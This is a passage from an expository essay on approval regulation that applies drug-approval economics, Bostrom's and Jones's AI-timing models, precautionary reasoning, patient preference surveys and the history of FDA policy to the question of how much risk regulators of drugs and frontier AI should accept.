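The even chance of success might also no longer hold if the rule changed. A company that privately thinks its drug is useless may still pay for a trial if approval would be lucrative enough. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) examines this problem, using $50 million as a deliberately low estimate of the cost of final-stage trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, the trial is worth paying for only if approval would bring in more than $2 billion. If the chance is 27.9%, the threshold falls to about $180 million. A laxer rule could therefore attract worse drugs, which would make it a mistake. The paper nonetheless concludes that the FDA could loosen its standard in one of the cases the paper works through. It leaves out some other deterrents to bad drugs, such as lawsuits and insurers who won't pay.

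Later researchers have asked patients how they would weigh the two errors against each other, rather than inferring this from national statistics. *Use of Bayesian decision analysis in the design of patient-centered clinical trials* (2025) did this for kidney-failure devices and found that the 2.5% convention does not necessarily match the preferences of people on dialysis. In 2026, the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, in which researchers combine new results with what they believed beforehand. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), companies that want the flexibility of a Bayesian design must do more work in advance to show how often it would give the wrong answer.

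### When to stop testing

The approval inequality assumes that a regulator has to decide today, but regulators can usually ask for more evidence. The statistician Abraham Wald solved a general version of this problem in 1945. A decision-maker sets two thresholds and tracks the probability that something is good as results come in. The decision-maker approves if the probability rises to the upper threshold, rejects if it falls to the lower one, and keeps testing in between.

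The upper standard should be higher than *L*/(*L* + *G*). At that cutoff, approval has an expected value of zero, so the public loses nothing by waiting another month, and the extra data might show that the product is bad. As the probability that the product is good rises, the public loses more by waiting and learns less from new data, until waiting is no longer worthwhile.

In Wald's model, one person pays for the tests and makes the decision. In drug approval, the company pays and the regulator decides. Daniel Carpenter modeled this kind of regulation in 2004, concentrating on what a regulator learns from one decision to the next. In *Research and the Approval Process* (2019), Henry and Ottaviani split Wald's decision-maker into a company and a regulator. The company profits from approval whether or not the product is good, and can abandon its research at any time. The regulator bears none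 of the cost of research but wants only good products on the market.

They compared three arrangements, which roughly follow the history of American drug law. In the early 20th century, doctors judged drugs on whatever evidence companies chose to present. From 1938 the FDA could ask for more. After 1962 it could set standards of evidence in advance.

When the company controls the evidence, it stops testing as soon as it has just enough for the regulator to approve. Suppose that 10 of every 100 products are good, that *L* is 20 and *G* is 100, and that testing is free and instant. The company can get 60 approved: all 10 good ones, and 50 bad ones whose early results looked promising enough. The good products' gains of 1,000 equal the bad products' losses of 1,000, so the public is no better off than with no new products. A regulator who could commit to a high standard would approve only the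 10 good ones.

But testing takes money and time. A company that faces a higher standard expects to spend more before it gets approval, so it gives up sooner when early results are disappointing. Some of the products it drops are good, and these are also false rejections, even though the regulator never sees an application. Henry and Ottaviani find that when testing is expensive enough, or delay harmful enough, society usually does better if the company decides when to apply and the regulator can only say yes or no. Their result counts the company's profits as part of society's gains, so someone who cared only about patients would be less ready to let the company decide when to apply.

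One of their results favors rules announced in advance. A regulator who can demand more evidence at any point will tend to keep demanding it, and companies that anticipate this will do less research. If the regulator can commit to a standard beforehand, it should choose a more lenient one than it would otherwise insist on, because companies will then keep researching doubtful products for longer, and both sides gain. Part of the value of a fixed rule therefore comes from the commitment itself, regardless of where the standard is set. The best standard still varies from product to product, depending on what is at stake and how promising the product looked at the start.

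Companies also differ in how easily they can pay for tests. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, modeled a regulator who knows less about a product than the company does. When testing is short, false approvals are more likely for companies that can test cheaply, which tend to be large, and most false rejections are of small companies' products. When testing is long, the pattern reverses. So even a regulator who applied the same standard to every company would make different mistakes with large and small ones.

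### When a regulator can change its mind

Henry and Ottaviani assumed that approval is permanent. If a regulator can withdraw a product, approving a bad one does less harm. Suppose officials would pull a bad headache pill from shops after it had done a quarter of the harm. Its *L* falls from 20 to 5, and the cutoff falls from 0.91 to 0.71. For the cancer drug, the cutoff falls from 0.17 to about 0.05.

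Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with experimentation*, analyzed this case in two stages, with tests before a launch and further learning after it. They concluded that regulators who require advance authorization should grant it leniently. They also thought that companies should be free from lawsuits over products with large benefits to others, since the threat of liability would discourage those products. For products with small benefits to others, they thought liability was useful for discouraging excessive testing. The economist Joshua Gans puts more trust in liability. He argues that it and other after-the-fact remedies outperform advance restrictions in many scenarios, and he applies this argument to AI.

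The value of being able to withdraw approval depends on how much harm happens before anyone acts and how much of it they can undo. If all the harm comes at once, the power to withdraw is worth nothing and the cutoff returns to 0.91. An AI company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. Mergers are a milder example, since courts can break up a merged firm, but only at considerable cost. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) studied activities of this sort, where nobody learns the true harm until someone goes ahead, and worked out when a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision.

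### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Some economists have applied similar reasoning to AI as a whole, weighing faster growth and better medicine against the risk that everyone dies.

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, imagined a planner who decides how many years to use an AI that speeds up growth but might cause human extinction. While people use it, their consumption grows at a rate *g*, and there is a chance *δ* of extinction each year. After *T* years the planner switches it off. Both the growth and the danger then stop. If *u*(*c*) is the value of a year of life at consumption *c*, the planner wants to maximize

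*e*^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*), where *c* = *c*₀*e*^(*gT*).

The exponential at the front is the chance that humanity survives. One more year of AI raises consumption by *g* but puts the whole of *u*(*c*) at risk with probability *δ*. The planner should therefore stop when

*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/*δ*.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about six for Americans today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra consumption. With growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, the right side is 10, so the planner starts using AI and stops once a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

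How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, which economists measure with a number called relative risk aversion. When this number is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, but when it is 2 or higher, there is a limit to how good wealth can make life.

| Relative risk aversion | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction |
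|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

A planner using the value in the first row accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction, and one using the value in the second row accepts about one in 23. Economists regularly use both values, and they can't determine which is right by studying AI.

The answer is also sensitive to the annual risk. If it is 2%, the right side of the equation is 5, which is already below six, and the planner never switches the AI on. If the risk is halved from 1% to 0.5%, a planner with a risk aversion of 1 would run the AI for 140 years and accept a 50% chance of extinction in total, because each year of growth now carries less risk. Consumption would by then be over a million times today's, which is a good reason not to take the first row literally.

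Longer lives justify accepting more risk than greater wealth does. At a risk aversion of 2, if a year of life today is worth 6 units, a year with unlimited wealth is worth only 7. A planner would therefore accept a one-time extinction risk of at most one in seven, or 14%, in return for unlimited wealth. If the same AI also doubled everyone's remaining years, the outcome would be worth 14 rather than 7, and the planner would accept a risk of up to 57%. Discounting later years would lower that figure, but Jones likewise finds that people should tolerate much more risk from an AI that reduces mortality. Because such an AI offers more life in return for a risk to life, the limit on the value of wealth no longer keeps the acceptable risk low.

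Jones's planner can only use the AI or stop, and never learns anything about the danger. Tom Houlden's summary and extension of the paper added ordinary growth without AI and the possibility of making AI safer during a pause. An error in the code affected the table of optimal pauses, and Houlden reported in August 2025 that the corrected code showed some pauses to be worthwhile. Spending might also reduce the danger. Jones (2025), a set of lecture slides titled *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, is based on papers that include one on how much to spend on lowering AI's existential risk.

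### Waiting in order to learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a planner who can learn about the risks of a new technology. The technology is more productive than the old one and improves faster, but it might be dangerous. Each year without a disaster is some evidence that it isn't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to 26%.

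In these conditions the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and usually faster later. The planner lets a sector of the economy adopt it once the damage it could do there falls below a threshold, which changes over time. In their online appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman show that the threshold is lower if the old technology is also improving quickly, since there is then less to gain by switching. The threshold is a safety limit, but it comes from weighing costs and benefits and has to be recalculated as people learn.

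They also found that a faster-growing technology can justify slower adoption. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, rapid progress increases both the value of success and the harm from a disaster. This makes it more attractive to wait and learn more about the risk.

Unregulated companies adopt the technology inefficiently because other people bear some of the damage. A rule that treats all sectors alike would help but would not generally be enough. An AI that writes advertising and an AI that runs a power grid may use the same model, but a mistake in running the grid is much worse. The uniform floor discussed earlier has the same problem on a smaller scale.

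The case for waiting depends on people learning about the danger as time passes, but in Ottaviani and Wickelgren's setting they learn only by going ahead. If AI is like that, a regulator who keeps it out of every sector will know no more about the danger in ten years than today. The regulator would learn more from a small, reversible rollout than from a ban, provided that a small rollout can reveal the danger of a large one.

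### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), known for early warnings about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), argues for accepting very high risks. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who has to choose between a dangerous operation and certain death from the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure aging.

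The basic calculation takes one line. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes that everyone could face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it also made life twice as good, that would rise to 67%.

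A launch can be delayed rather than ruled out, so Bostrom also considers when to launch. Safety research might lower *x* during a delay, but people continue to die in the meantime. Suppose everyone has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, to match the 40 years above. When the risk from a launch is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it cuts that risk by at least about 1.9 percentage points. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, the best delay is about nine years, which lowers the risk to 19%. If the risk starts at 10% and falls at the same rate, it is best to launch without delay.

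Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. An early launch is favored both when research is very fast, because little risk soon remains to remove, and when it is very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk. If doom is nearly certain and research makes hardly any progress, it is best never to launch. Under many assumptions, Bostrom favors reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full use, when a pause would do the most good.

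The 1-in-40 chance overstates the harm from waiting, at least in the near term. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, less than a third of 1 in 40. At that lower rate, the nine-year delay becomes about 20 years. That is too long, because people's chance of dying rises as they age, so a realistic delay lies between the two.

Discounting future years also makes the best delay longer, because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. The exception is when life after superintelligence would be so much better that impatient people want it soon.

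Bostrom's paper deliberately considers only people who are already alive. A note on the version posted to a forum says that other factors matter too, including the interests of future generations. Bostrom's 2003 work shows that if future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction, because the delay loses only a small part of the future that extinction would destroy.

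The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and expects to face the same risks as everyone else, called the push to accelerate AI abhorrent in present circumstances. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that people care about more than their own remaining years, such as their children's happiness or the world not ending. The respondent agreed, and accepted that concern for children favors a later launch, but pointed out that concern for aging parents favors an earlier one.

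Adding up life-years also doesn't account for how the risk is distributed. The total is the same whether everyone faces a 97% chance of death or 97% of people certainly die so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Few people would agree to the second arrangement. Someone who rejects it but accepts the first needs a reason from outside the calculation, such as that everybody shares the gamble equally.

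### When a fixed limit does better

If a regulator had perfect information at no cost, weighing each product's risks against its benefits would never do worse than applying a fixed limit, because the regulator could always approve the same products the limit would allow. The case for a limit therefore has to rest on the costs and errors of weighing.

Judging each product individually takes time and money, which is hardest to justify when the products are alike. Suppose that *L* is 20 and that *G* varies only from 8 to 12 within a class of products. The right cutoffs then run from 0.63 to 0.71, and a single floor of 0.67 loses at most about 0.03 units per product on average. If individual review costs more than that, the floor is better, even though it gets a few cases wrong. For the cancer drugs, a floor of 0.9 lost 32 units per drug, so even extensive review could be worthwhile.

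A floor on *p* gives companies a reason to overstate how likely a product is to work, and a risk-benefit test gives them a reason to exaggerate *G* too. Suppose a company describes a product worth 2 as worth 100, and the regulator believes it. With *L* = 20 and *p* = 0.5, approval loses the public 9 units, while approving a product truly worth 100 with the same *p* gains it 40. A regulator who believed every such claim would still do better than one who refused every product, unless more than about 80% of the claims were false. But if *L* is 90, a product truly worth 100 gains the public only 5 units and a falsely described one loses 44, so believing every claim is worse than refusing every product if just over 10% of the claims are false. Manipulation is therefore a serious argument against weighing when the benefits and risks are close, but a weak one when the benefits are much larger.

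A regulator's own incentives may also distort how it weighs risks against benefits. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator whom others will criticize once the results are known. In the model, the regulator limits or delays approval even when no new evidence is expected. A fixed limit gives officials some protection from criticism, since they can point to the rule they followed, but it doesn't help the people who needed the product if the limit was too strict.

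The two tests become more alike when the possible loss is very large. If *L* is a million and *G* is 100, a product meets the approval inequality only when its chance of failure is below about 1 in 10,000. Doubling *G* moves this limit to 1 in 5,000, and halving it moves the limit to 1 in 20,000. A regulator could spend years estimating the benefits precisely and still have no test that can distinguish between such small chances of failure. A limit set in advance would work almost as well, and the regulator would have to estimate only the chance of failure, not *G* and *L* too. If nobody can estimate even that chance well enough to tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 10, the inequality can't settle the decision, and people have to rely on arguments about precaution.

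## Moral arguments and preference surveys

The approval inequality gives equal weight to a death caused by a bad product and a death caused by the lack of a good one. Many people would object that a regulator who approves a harmful drug does something worse than one who keeps a helpful drug off the market.

### Whether refusing a drug is like killing

The case for counting the deaths equally is clearest from the position of people who aren't yet sick. Suppose that under a cautious rule for new leukemia drugs, 50 patients a year would die for lack of treatment, while under a lenient rule 10 would die of side effects and the other 40 would live. Anyone who might get leukemia should prefer the lenient rule, because it gives them a better chance of surviving and they have no reason to care whether the disease or the drug would kill them.

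Many philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. In a standard example, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting the visitor's organs. Almost everyone thinks the surgeon must let the five die. If approving a dangerous drug resembles killing the visitor, and refusing a good one resembles letting the five die, a regulator should be cautious even when caution leads to more deaths.

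But the comparison fits drug approval badly. The visitor gains nothing from the operation and never agreed to it, while a patient takes a drug in the hope of getting better. The regulator who refuses a drug also stops others from providing it. If a passer-by is about to throw a rope to a drowning swimmer and a third person grabs the passer-by's arm, we wouldn't say that the third person merely allowed the swimmer to drown. A regulator who threatens to prosecute a company for selling a drug to a willing patient is in a similar position.

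The philosopher Jessica Flanigan uses the distinction between killing and letting die to oppose approval requirements. In *Responsibility and Regulation* (2018), she argues that a manufacturer isn't to blame when patients knowingly take a dangerous drug and die, because they accepted the risk. When patients die because the law kept a drug from them, she holds the people who blocked their access responsible.

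Comparing experimental drugs to a rope makes most of them look more promising than they are. Only about 5% of the cancer drugs that enter clinical trials win approval. If 19 of every 20 objects that people threw to swimmers were useless, and a few would drag the swimmer under, it would sometimes be sensible to stop someone from throwing one. But this argument is about the odds, which a risk-benefit test already takes into account.

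A regulator could still give some extra weight to harm from approved products. For the cancer drug discussed earlier, with *L* = 20, *G* = 100 and an even chance of working, the expected benefit is 50 and the expected harm is 10. The regulator would refuse the drug only if it gave harm more than five times the weight of benefit. For a headache pill with *G* = 2 and a 92% chance of working, a weight of 1.2 would be enough. The distinction between doing and allowing harm can therefore decide close cases, but it would need an implausibly large weight to justify refusing a drug like arsenic trioxide.

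One reason to give some extra weight to harms from approved products is that people rely on approval. Doctors and patients assume that somebody competent has checked an approved drug, so a patient injured by one can fairly complain of being misled. But the regulator can often address that complaint by disclosing the danger, as the FDA does in its boxed warning on arsenic trioxide. The power to license also makes a regulator more responsible for its refusals, just as a lifeguard who orders all other swimmers to stay out of the water has a stronger duty to rescue people than an ordinary bather does.

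### Consent and the terminally ill

A group of terminally ill patients and their supporters made some of these arguments in the D.C. Circuit's *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007). They claimed a constitutional right to buy drugs that had passed Phase I, the first stage of human trials. A Phase I trial usually has 20 to 80 participants and mainly checks whether a drug is safe enough for further testing. A divided panel recognized the right in 2006, but the full court reversed that decision by eight to two.

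The Alliance compared the FDA to someone who blocks a rescue, which is a wrong under common law. The majority replied that the law protects necessary aid, and that nobody can know whether an experimental drug is necessary until the trials are over. The Alliance also argued that a cancer patient may risk death by taking a drug, just as the victim of an attack may risk death by fighting back. The majority answered that self-defense covers reasonable force, not "enormous risks" from drugs with no proven effect. It found no tradition in American law of a right "to assume any level of risk".

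Judge Judith Rogers, dissenting, thought the majority had described the right too narrowly. She saw it as a right to try to save one's own life. The government might still have good reasons to restrict such a right, but it would have to prove them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2008, according to the docket on CertPool.

The court did not decide the moral question. It said that Congress and the FDA could strike a different balance, and that arguments about morality and acceptable risk should be made to them.

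Flanigan goes much further than the Alliance. In Cato Unbound's *Respect Patients' Choices to Self-Medicate* (2017), Flanigan defends a right to use unapproved treatments and prohibited drugs, and to buy medicines without a prescription, whether or not the patient is dying. Officials let adults climb cliffs without ropes and work on fishing boats, so Flanigan sees no good reason to stop them from taking risks with medicines. In the same debate, Cato Unbound's *Tear Up the Permission Slip* (2017) quotes Flanigan's point that patients can consent to a dangerous drug but "cannot consent to policies" that make them suffer or die while waiting.

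One problem is that patients would know little about the drug. If 80 people take a drug in Phase I and none dies, the true death rate could still be almost 4%. The FDA had told the Alliance that before making a drug widely available, it wanted a reasonably precise idea of how many patients respond and enough experience to detect serious side effects. Flanigan could answer that people can consent to an unknown risk as long as they know it is unknown. That seems right for someone with a month to live and no other treatment, but it is less convincing for someone buying a new headache pill, who probably assumes that the unknown risk is small.

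Wide access could also stop anyone from finding out which drugs work. A company that could sell a drug after Phase I would have less reason to pay for larger trials. Patients who could buy the drug would have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. Future patients, who had no say in the arrangement, would then have to choose among drugs that nobody had properly tested. This is a serious objection to selling every drug after Phase I, but a much weaker one to exceptions for patients who can't join a trial anyway.

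In his Cato Unbound reply, *Autonomy without Warrant; Information without Guidance* (2017), the bioethicist Craig Klugman raised the more basic objection that no scientific evidence shows that open access saves lives. He also pointed to thalidomide, which the FDA did not approve in that period. Only 17 American babies were born with injuries from the drug.

The Right to Try Act, which became law in 2018, gave some patients part of what the Alliance had wanted. People with life-threatening illnesses who have run out of approved treatments and can't join a trial may get certain drugs after Phase I without the FDA's permission, if the company agrees. Zaich (2019), in *An Examination of the Right to Try Act of 2017*, expected most companies to keep using the FDA's older expanded access program instead. Zaich begins with Andrea Sloan, a 45-year-old attorney whose ovarian cancer was too advanced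 for her to join a trial of the drug her doctors suggested. In 2013 supporters petitioned the head of BioMarin, which was developing the drug. The Act would not have required BioMarin to give it to her.

### People who never agreed

Thalidomide is a poor example of what can go wrong when people take risks with their own bodies, because the worst injuries were to children whose mothers took the drug. The mothers could accept a risk to themselves in return for relief from nausea, but their children got no such benefit and couldn't consent.

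The same problem arises with AI. Someone who asks a model for tax advice can accept the risk that the advice is wrong. But if a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the criminal's consent does not justify the harm to patients, who may never have used the model. Flanigan's argument rests on people's right to make choices about themselves, so it does not support releasing a model whose main dangers fall on others.

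Imposing a risk on bystanders is not always wrong. People who never drive face some danger from cars, but they also benefit from ambulances and deliveries. Suppose a model lowers everyone's annual risk of death by 5 in a million through better medicine and raises it by 1 in a million through cyberattacks. Everyone is safer overall, including people who have never heard of the model. Now suppose only subscribers get the better medicine, while the attacks mostly hit hospitals in countries where few people can afford a subscription. The model might save as many lives in total, but the patients in those hospitals bear a risk and get no benefit in return.

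A risk-benefit test that only adds up gains and losses would treat the two cases alike. A fairer version would limit the risk to people who don't share enough of the benefit. Britain's HSE did something similar when it suggested an upper limit on risk to the public ten times stricter than the one for workers, who are at least paid. An elected legislature could set such a limit for AI, which would give its own citizens a kind of collective say but give people in other countries none.

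### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

All these comparisons depend on estimating the risks. When nobody can, officials often appeal to the precautionary principle, which European product law already requires them to take into account. In its strong form, the principle is that a regulator should stop any activity that might cause serious harm until someone shows that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction, because each carries a possibility of serious harm. Blocking a reactor can mean dirtier air, and patients can die while a drug is delayed. Sunstein thinks people believe the principle provides clear guidance because they focus on one vivid danger and overlook the others. People also tend to fear losing what they have more than they regret missing a benefit.

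The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), defended a much narrower version. It uses a rule known as maximin, under which a decision-maker compares the worst possible result of each option and chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. Gardiner adapted the conditions for using it from the philosopher John Rawls:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the possible outcomes.
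- They care relatively little about any gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that nobody should accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

A new lipstick dye of unknown toxicity could meet all four. Refusing it would at worst leave people with one less shade of red to choose from, whereas approving it could cause cancer. Sunstein's objection fails here because only one option has a terrible worst case. The principle doesn't help with the Alliance's patients, for whom the worst result of waiting was also death.

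Where Gardiner's conditions hold, the principle works much like a minimum safety threshold, because extra benefits can't make up for an unacceptable worst case. The main dispute about frontier AI is over the second condition, that people care little about the gains. Bostrom's surgery analogy implies that this condition fails, and a parent of a child with an incurable disease might agree. The condition is easier to meet when a regulator is deciding whether to hold back one model for three months, because most people would lose little by using the previous model in the meantime. The principle is therefore a stronger argument for delaying a particular release than for giving up a whole technology. But a delay achieves less if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model.

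The fourth condition raises a different difficulty, because nobody can call an outcome realistic without some idea of how likely it is. A rough idea can be enough to show that a disaster isn't far-fetched and still be too vague for the approval inequality to settle the decision. This is a reply to a critic who says that the regulator should put the rough idea into the inequality instead of using maximin.

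The risk of irreversible harm is another reason to delay approval, but delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before a treatment that would have helped is approved. Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophes, including some whose probability nobody can estimate, but wants officials to consider the downsides of those precautions.

### What 540 people would risk to lose weight

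Moral arguments can't show how much risk patients would accept for a given benefit, but researchers can ask them. In an FDA-sponsored survey, 540 American adults with obesity compared hypothetical weight-loss devices that differed in effectiveness, safety and other features.

The method is known as a discrete-choice experiment. If many people choose a device that takes off more weight even though it is more likely to kill them, researchers can work out roughly how much the extra weight loss is worth to them. They give each feature a score that best explains the pattern of choices. The maximum acceptable risk is the risk at which the harm exactly cancels the benefit:

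maximum acceptable risk = value of the benefit / value lost per percentage point of risk.

Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, give a simple example. If a benefit is worth 5 points and each percentage point of risk subtracts half a point, patients would accept a risk of up to 10%. The formula assumes that each extra percentage point is equally bad, but researchers can adjust it where that isn't so.

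In the obesity survey, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death from a device in return for losing about 10% of their body weight and keeping it off for five years.

The FDA used the survey when it reviewed the Maestro, an implant that treats obesity by interrupting nerve signals between the brain and the stomach. According to the agency's trial summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Maestro Rechargeable System*, researchers assigned 162 people to the working device and 77 to a sham device. After a year, the first group had lost an average of 24.4% of their excess weight and the second group 15.9%. The difference of 8.5 percentage points fell short of the trial's target of 10. The device also missed its other effectiveness target but met its safety target.

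The FDA approved it anyway in 2015. Drug Discovery and Development reports that the agency's advisers thought the benefits outweighed the risks for suitable patients, partly because the weight loss seemed to last for 18 months. The FDA also considered the survey, in which some patients said they would accept the risks for the expected weight loss. RTI International, whose researchers worked on the survey, called this the first time a patient preference study had affected the approval of a new device.

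The survey gives the Maestro less support than it first appears to, because the trial didn't show that the device offers the trade-off patients said they would accept. Excess weight made up about 39% of the average participant's body weight, so the working-device group lost about 9.5% of their body weight, close to the survey's 10%. But the sham group lost about 6%, so only about 3% was due to the device itself. The trial also couldn't show that the risk of death was as low as 1 in 10,000. None of the 157 people who received the working implant died, but a true death rate of almost 2% could have produced the same result.

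Under 2012 FDA guidance quoted in MDIC's *Patient Centered Benefit-Risk Project Report* (2015), the agency may approve a device even if "only a minority of the intended patient population" would accept its risks, provided doctors and patients have the information to choose well. This rule makes sense for an implant, which other patients can decline, but not for a product that endangers bystanders, because the cautious majority would bear the risk too.

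Patient preference surveys are still optional. FDA's *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026) announced guidance on using them from early trials through enforcement, and reported that companies were submitting more of them. In *Design, Conduct, and Use of Patient Preference Studies*, European regulators said they seldom received any.

### Natalizumab and a rare brain infection

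Natalizumab is an unusually effective drug for multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord. *Therapeutic Applications of Immunobiologics in Autoimmune and Inflammatory Diseases* reports that the drug cut relapses by about 68% in its main trial. Natalizumab can also cause progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a brain infection. *Biologics in Paediatric Crohn's Disease* gives the risk as about 1 in 1,000 patients and reports that the drug left the market for a time, then returned under strict limits.

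In one discrete-choice survey, 651 people with multiple sclerosis chose between hypothetical treatments. They would accept a 0.38% annual risk (about 1 in 260) of death or disability from PML if treatment cut their relapses from four to one and extended the time before their disability got worse from three years to five. The typical respondent would therefore probably have accepted natalizumab's average risk if the drug delivered that benefit.

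They would also have accepted a 0.39% annual risk of death from liver failure, or a 0.48% risk of death from leukemia. Fairchild and colleagues explain why a regulator should not treat these as three separate allowances and approve a drug with all three risks. Each risk would offset the whole benefit on its own, so a drug with all three would impose three times as much harm as the benefit could justify. If harm rises in proportion to risk, and a third of the benefit is set against each risk, patients would accept only about 0.13% for PML, 0.13% for liver failure and 0.16% for leukemia.

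A single figure also hides large differences between patients. In *Risk Acceptance in Multiple Sclerosis Patients on Natalizumab Treatment*, Tur, Tintoré and colleagues (2013) asked 114 patients on natalizumab and 22 on milder drugs how willing they would be, on a scale from 0 to 10, to stay on a drug at various levels of risk. At a 1-in-5,000 annual risk of a serious side effect, the natalizumab patients averaged 7.5 and the others 4.8. At 1 in 50, the averages were 3.0 and 1.6. Tur and colleagues couldn't tell whether bolder patients had chosen natalizumab or whether patients had become bolder after needing a stronger drug. If patients had become bolder, a regulator who surveys only current users will overestimate how much risk new patients would accept. Some patients won't accept any risk, and an editorial quoted in Cleveland Clinic's *A Window Into Patients' Perceptions of the Risks of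 Multiple Sclerosis Therapies* expressed concern that so many seemed to refuse even small risks for a reasonable benefit.

Patients often don't know the risks that a survey would spell out. In one trial described in *A systematic review to explore patients' MS knowledge and MS risk knowledge*, 51.5% of participants underestimated the risk of PML after two years on natalizumab. This weakens the argument from consent, because someone who signs a form without understanding the danger hasn't really accepted it. Better explanations could help, and a patient who underestimates a risk might still accept it if they knew its true size.

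### Polls on AI rules

Polls on AI usually ask for opinions without making people choose between a risk and a benefit. For example, the AI Now Institute quotes a report that 52% of Americans in a January 2022 poll, taken before ChatGPT existed, supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA approves drugs. That figure doesn't show how many would still have agreed if approval took two years.

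The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also left out what people might have to give up for stricter regulation. Among American adults, 58% worried more that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Those respondents chose something close to a safety minimum, but the headline result doesn't include what they thought they would be giving up.

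Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, came closer to asking respondents to make a sacrifice in *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025). When the question mentioned no tradeoff, 97% of American adults agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. When respondents had to choose, 80% still wanted to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development even with fewer rules.

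But "more slowly" is vague. One respondent might have imagined waiting a few extra months for a better chatbot, and another might have imagined a parent's cancer treatment arriving too late. A discrete-choice survey could specify what would be delayed and for how long. For example, researchers could ask respondents to choose between a policy that brings a new cancer treatment in five years with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a month-long power failure and one that brings it in eight years with a 1-in-10,000 chance. From many such choices, they could calculate how much risk the public would accept to get the treatment a year sooner.

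The results of an AI survey would be harder to use than those of the obesity survey. Many people struggle with small probabilities even when the risk is to their own brain, and few have experienced the disasters that an AI survey would describe. Someone unwilling to accept any extra risk of a power failure also can't opt out of it the way a patient can decline an implant.

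## What studies of drug approval found

Surveys show how much risk people think they would accept, but the history of drug approval is closer to an experiment. Congress made FDA approval stricter in 1962 and faster from 1992, and researchers have tried to measure what patients gained and lost each time. Three episodes, however, probably changed drug policy more than any of these estimates did.

### Thalidomide, AIDS and Vioxx

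A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. When an American company applied in 1960 to sell it in the United States, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more evidence of safety. The drug was still not on sale there when doctors linked it to birth defects in late 1961.

Congress passed the stricter law the next year. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Peltzman (1973) pointed out that the FDA had kept thalidomide off the market under the old law. The new law's main addition, a requirement to prove that a drug works, wouldn't have stopped thalidomide, because it was an effective sedative. The real gap in the old law was that it let the company give the drug to American doctors for experimental use with little supervision, and the 1962 law tightened the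 rules on that. Thalidomide shows that a slow review can prevent a disaster, but we can't learn from one case how often that happens or how much harm other slow reviews did.

In October 1988 more than 1,000 AIDS activists demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters and accused the agency of letting patients die while it waited for data. The FDA had approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in 1987, less than four months after the company applied. In the drug's main trial, 19 of 137 patients on a placebo had died, compared with one of 145 on AZT. The activists wanted the same urgency for other drugs. In 1992 the agency created accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease based on the drug's effect on a substitute measure, such as a blood count, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then has to confirm the benefit in further trials.

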